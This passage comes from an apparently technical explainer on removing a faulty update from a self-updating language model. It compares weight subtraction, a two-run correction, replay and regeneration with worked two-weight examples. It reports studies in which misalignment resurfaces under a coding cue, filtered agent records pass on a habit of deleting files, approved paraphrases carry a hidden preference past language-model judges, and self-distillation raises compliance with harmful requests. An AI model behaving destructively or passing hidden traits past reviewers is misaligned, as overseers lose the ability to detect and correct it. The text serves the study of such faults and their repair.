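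Task arithmetic applies the same subtraction to whole fine-tuning runs. A task vector is the change in a model's weights from learning a task. Adding the vector to a related model can give it the ability, and subtracting the vector can remove a behaviour. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists subtraction as an effective way to remove a particular behaviour. Subtraction needs only the stored vector, so it is attractive to an operator who has logged weight differences. But in a chain of updates, later training started from weights that already contained the change the operator wants to subtract.

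### How later training alters an earlier update

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. A bad update adds 2 to each, which moves the model to (2, 2). Later training on good data moves the first weight halfway to 1 and the second all the way to 1, so the model ends at (1.5, 1). Without the bad update, the same training would have moved the model from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), which is the retrained reference.

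The log records the bad update as (2, 2). Subtracting it from the final weights gives (−0.5, −1), which is more than twice as far from the reference as the model was before the repair. Subtracting a smaller multiple doesn't solve the problem either, because any multiple of (2, 2) changes both weights by the same amount, and only the first weight is wrong. The best multiple, a quarter of the update, gives (1, 0.5) and removes about 30% of the error.

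Later training halved the bad update's effect on the first weight and erased its effect on the second, so by the end of training the update had become (1, 0). Subtracting (1, 0) gives (0.5, 1), which is exactly the reference. The operator therefore needs to know what later training turned the update into, which the log doesn't record.

Later training can also strengthen an earlier fault. Consistency training, for example, penalises a model when its answers to similar prompts disagree. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that this can amplify misaligned behaviour that is already coherent. Subtracting the logged change could then leave some of the fault in place.

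### Estimating what the update became

Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, proposes a way to estimate the altered change. Let w₀ be the model before the bad update, Δ the logged change, and T(w) the weights that the later training produces when it starts from w. The model in use is then T(w₀ + Δ), and the retrained reference is T(w₀). The operator runs the later training once more, this time starting from w₀ − Δ, and computes

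J = [ T(w₀ + Δ) − T(w₀ − Δ) ] / 2

The operator then subtracts J from the model in use. In the example, the extra run starts from (−2, −2) and ends at (−0.5, 1). Half the difference between (1.5, 1) and (−0.5, 1) is (1, 0), which is the right correction. The correction is exact because the later training shifts each weight by a fixed fraction of its distance from 1. A neural network's response is more complicated, so J is only an estimate for one.

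Sweeney proves how accurate the correction can be when later training responds smoothly to its starting point. If the operator subtracts the exact change as altered by later training, the remaining error is at most a constant times the square of the bad update's size, so halving the update cuts this limit to a quarter. If later training turns the update in a new direction, subtracting any multiple of the logged change leaves an error that shrinks only in proportion to the update's size. Estimating the altered change from two runs adds an error that is smaller still for small updates.

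The proof assumes that both runs do the later training on the same examples in the same order, with the same settings and random seed, and differ only in where they start. Sweeney's analysis also starts the optimizer's running averages from zero in the later phase, so the proof doesn't cover a model that carries them from one update to the next.

An operator with all these records can more simply run the later training from w₀. That takes the same amount of computation as the run from w₀ − Δ, and it produces the retrained reference itself. Sweeney's reason for editing the model in use is to preserve characteristics of its particular training history, such as the data order and how the optimizer's state developed, but this is a weak reason when the operator can repeat that order exactly. The proof that subtraction fails is more useful to an operator than the repair.

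### Results on small models

Sweeney tested the idea on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. Each model first learned a public skill, then learned 64 invented secret codes attached to project names, and then learned to refuse questions about those projects. Sweeney aimed to remove the secrets but keep the refusals, even though the refusal training had started from a model that knew the secrets.

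The edit had two adjustable numbers, λ and γ:

new weights = current weights − λΔ − γ(J − Δ)

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary subtraction, and setting both numbers to 1 gives the edit in the theorem. The software tried 24 combinations, rejected any that damaged the public skill or left the secrets too easy to pick out from decoys, and kept the one that produced the strongest refusals on validation prompts.

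Sweeney scored refusals on a scale where 0 is the model before the edit and 1 is the retrained reference. On each of the three models, the selected edit scored higher than ordinary subtraction in all 20 trials, by 0.33 to 0.44 on average. The two methods hid the secrets about equally well. With new random seeds, the average gains on these models were 0.24 to 0.40, and the gain on a model with eight billion weights was 0.35 over ten trials.

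Much of the gain came from tuning. Sweeney also tested edits that subtract only a multiple of J, chosen from 24 options. On average, these edits beat ordinary subtraction by about 0.04 on the 1.5-billion-weight model, 0.09 on the one-billion-weight model and 0.24 on the smallest. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, the software set γ to 2.0 in 14 of the 20 trials and to −0.5 in the other six. These values are the limits of the permitted range, whereas the theorem's value is 1. The experiments therefore show that a second adjustable direction helps, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem's particular correction.

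The tuning also requires a test for each later behaviour the operator wants to keep. Sweeney had only one such behaviour to keep, refusal, and one later phase of training. An operator with 180 later updates would need tests for all of them. These are one author's results on small models with small LoRA adapters. Sweeney leaves repeated later phases and the removal of several updates for future work.

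Training the model to make the secrets less likely, another common unlearning method, did far worse. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, it lowered the average refusal score to −43, meaning that refusals weakened by 43 times the gap between the original model and the reference. Sweeney's explanation is that refusal training had left the model near a low point of the refusal loss. A step that ignores refusals can easily raise that loss, and the method took many such steps.

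### How this compares with FedRecover

FedRecover and process sidecars both adjust a stored change to fit a different starting point, but FedRecover adjusts the honest clients' updates, while a process sidecar adjusts the bad update.

FedRecover saves work by reusing each measurement of a client's Hessian for several rounds, which is possible because the client's data stay the same. SEAL's training material changes with every update, so a measurement from update 130 would be a poor estimate for update 135. The operator would have to measure each update separately, which takes about as much work as repeating the training.

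A more important difference is that a self-updating model may write its own later training data, and after a bad update those data may carry the fault. In federated learning, the photos on a client's phone would exist whatever the global model did. Other client data may depend on the model, since a keyboard's suggestions may influence what people type. Whether the operator can remove the bad update and keep the later ones depends on who or what produced the later training data.

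### Later data from outside

Suppose update 120 taught the model false facts, and each update from 121 to 300 trained on a passage that a person wrote and chose without using the model. The operator restores version 119 and repeats the 180 later updates on the stored passages. Apart from rounding differences, the result matches the retrained reference. At the speed of SEAL's training runs, 180 updates would take about an hour and a half.

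Outside data can still depend on the model's behaviour. If users corrected the model's false answers and the operator trained on those corrections, replaying them would train the restored model to fix errors it never made. This is the same mistake as replaying client A's stored correction in the three-client example. The operator should leave out feedback on answers from the faulty versions, or collect it again using the restored model.

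An operator who skips the replay and relies on later good data to remove the fault may only hide it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested a similar repair on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned the model on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. After training on all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when the researchers added an instruction about coding, which resembled the insecure-code data, the misbehaviour returned on two of the eight questions. The effect can be small. In one case the instruction raised the rate of misaligned answers tenfold, but only to 0.41%. An operator checking whether a fault has gone should therefore include prompts that resemble the data in the bad update.

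### Data that people checked

Suppose that the altered model wrote the later training data and reviewers removed anything that looked harmful. Replaying only the approved text from version 119 may still be unsafe, because several experiments suggest that a model can pass on a trait through text that doesn't mention it, which researchers call subliminal learning.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a model to delete files and accounts when it had less destructive options. That model then wrote 400 records of safe tasks, such as listing directories and preparing reports. They discarded every record that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 word patterns such as "delet", "purg" and "wipe", then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining records, which numbered between 64 and 245 in the main runs. On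 ambiguous tasks, the copy chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original. In a simulated environment where it could look up information before acting, 33.9% of the copy's attempts permanently destroyed something, compared with 6.4% of the original's.

The three training runs behind the 35.5% average ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Dang and colleagues also found that this kind of training causes some of the increase regardless of the teacher's habits. That part disappeared when the model could investigate first, but the part due to the teacher's habit remained. Having a language model audit the records did not prevent the transfer either. The filter can create a pattern across the whole set that no single record shows.

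*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) controlled the meaning of the text more strictly. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was told that it loved a certain animal and then paraphrased sentences that other software had written on unrelated subjects. One language model judged whether each paraphrase was faithful, and a second checked a sample. When the animal was the dolphin, a copy of the original model trained on 10,000 approved paraphrases named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The gain was still 18 points when the sentences criticised dolphins. Of the five animals tested, only dolphins and eagles showed strong effects, and owls showed no clear effect.

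Neither team tested human reviewers. A person can spot a false claim or a dangerous instruction, but would probably struggle to see a preference in a faithful paraphrase about microscopes.

The effect may depend on how the operator trains the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it occurs only with LoRA adapters of certain sizes, or ranks, and disappears when training can change all the weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences from a copy that they had told to love wolves. With a rank-32 adapter, mentions of wolves in answers about favourite animals rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. With rank 512, the figure was 10.3%. When they left out the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that the model had trained with, the rank-32 figure fell to 12.9%.

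This is only partly reassuring for a self-updating model, because both conditions for transfer could hold. SEAL uses LoRA adapters, and a deployed model often trains and runs with the same system prompt. The GPT-4.1 nano results also came through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose the training method. An operator should therefore log which model version wrote each piece of text as well as who approved it. Gisler and colleagues suggest this kind of tracking, along with testing the model that wrote the data. If that model proves faulty, the operator can set aside everything it wrote, including text that passed review.

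### Data that the altered model wrote

The fault can also pass through the meaning of the text, without any review. The two-weight example shows this if the altered model writes the later training text. Suppose the text pulls each weight towards the midpoint between 1, the right value, and that weight's value in the model that wrote the text. The altered model is at (2, 2), so its text pulls both weights towards 1.5. As before, training moves the first weight halfway to its target and the second all the way. The table compares the model in use with four possible repairs.

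| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Subtract the logged change | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Process sidecar | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Replay the stored text from the clean version | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Let the clean version write new text | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The replay and the process sidecar give the same result because both are meant to recover the model that the stored text would have produced from a clean start. Neither changes the second weight, because the fault reached it entirely through the text, which is still in use. Even a perfect repeat of the original training therefore doesn't remove the fault from that weight.

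The operator can instead have version 119 write new text for update 121, train it on that text, have the resulting model write the text for update 122, and so on. This removes the bad update's influence on later updates, but the new updates will differ from the original ones. The clean model may draw different conclusions from the same passage, miss something that the altered model got right, or make new mistakes, and these differences then affect every later update. Retraining could therefore produce a range of models, so there is no longer a single retrained model to use as a reference. Each new update also needs its own acceptance test, because the old results apply to text and weights that the operator has discarded.

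Keeping only the outside passages and dropping the model's own sentences would avoid regeneration but lose most of the learning, since SEAL gained very little from the passages alone.

An operator could also keep the stored text and train on it by distillation, with the clean version 119 as the teacher. In distillation, a student model trains to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token, even if a different model wrote the text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the teacher determined which misaligned behaviour the student learned, while the data determined how much of it passed on. A well-behaved teacher could correct a misaligned student even on data similar to what had caused the misalignment. This wouldn't help with ordinary fine-tuning, which has no separate teacher. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the student learned from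 the records alone.

Regeneration can also go wrong when the starting model is sound. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a loop in which a model acts as its own teacher. In one version, the model answers a prompt that contains a short cue, such as "Excellent", and then trains to give the same answer without the cue. The updated model becomes the teacher for the next round. At the start, the models answered all 20 of the study's harmful prompts safely or refused.

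After repeated rounds, Qwen3 14B complied with 97% of the requests in a separate set of 440 unsafe questions, up from 31%. Phi-4 14B went from 26% to 94%. The models did as well as before on mathematics and following instructions, so they would have passed an acceptance test of ability. In another version, a simulated user praised the model for refusing, and compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. These figures are close to worst cases, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported each run at the point where its misalignment scores were highest. Neither the cue "Do not help with my request" nor training on randomly generated harmless prompts increased compliance.

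In a loop like this, the operator would have no single bad update to remove, because the model's behaviour gets worse over many rounds, each starting from the previous round's answers. Regenerating the text from version 119 with the same procedure could produce the same drift, so the operator would also have to change the procedure.

### Later edits to the weights themselves

If the later updates are short programs that use no training data, like those in Fan and colleagues' experiments, the operator can restore the clean version and rerun them with little computation.

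Subtraction sometimes works here too, though Sweeney notes that it relies on the unstated assumption that later changes leave the earlier one as it was. One of Fan and colleagues' edits added 0.5 to a timing parameter in many layers. Adding a fixed amount has the same effect whatever the parameter's previous value, so the operator could still subtract an earlier change exactly. Their edit to layer 8 removed 5% of a matrix's output along a direction u. If a bad update had earlier added D to that matrix, the edit would have turned D into D − 0.05 · u uᵀ D. An operator who kept u could compute the altered update and subtract it.

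Subtracting a bad update from the weights doesn't work if a later edit discarded information. Suppose a weight is 3, a bad update raises it to 9, and a later edit cuts every weight above 4 down to 4. Subtracting the logged change of 6 gives −2. Applying the later edit to the original weight instead gives the correct value, 3.

Replay gives the right arithmetic, but the model might not have made the same edits without the bad update. It chose the direction u by comparing its own hidden states, which would have been different without that update. A later edit may also exist only to compensate for the bad update. If the bad update made answers too long and a later edit shortened them, replaying that edit on the clean version would make answers too short. The operator should therefore treat each later edit as a new proposal and test the restored model with and without it. Fan and colleagues'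 sessions all started from the base weights, so their experiments do not show how many edits in a chain would pass this test.
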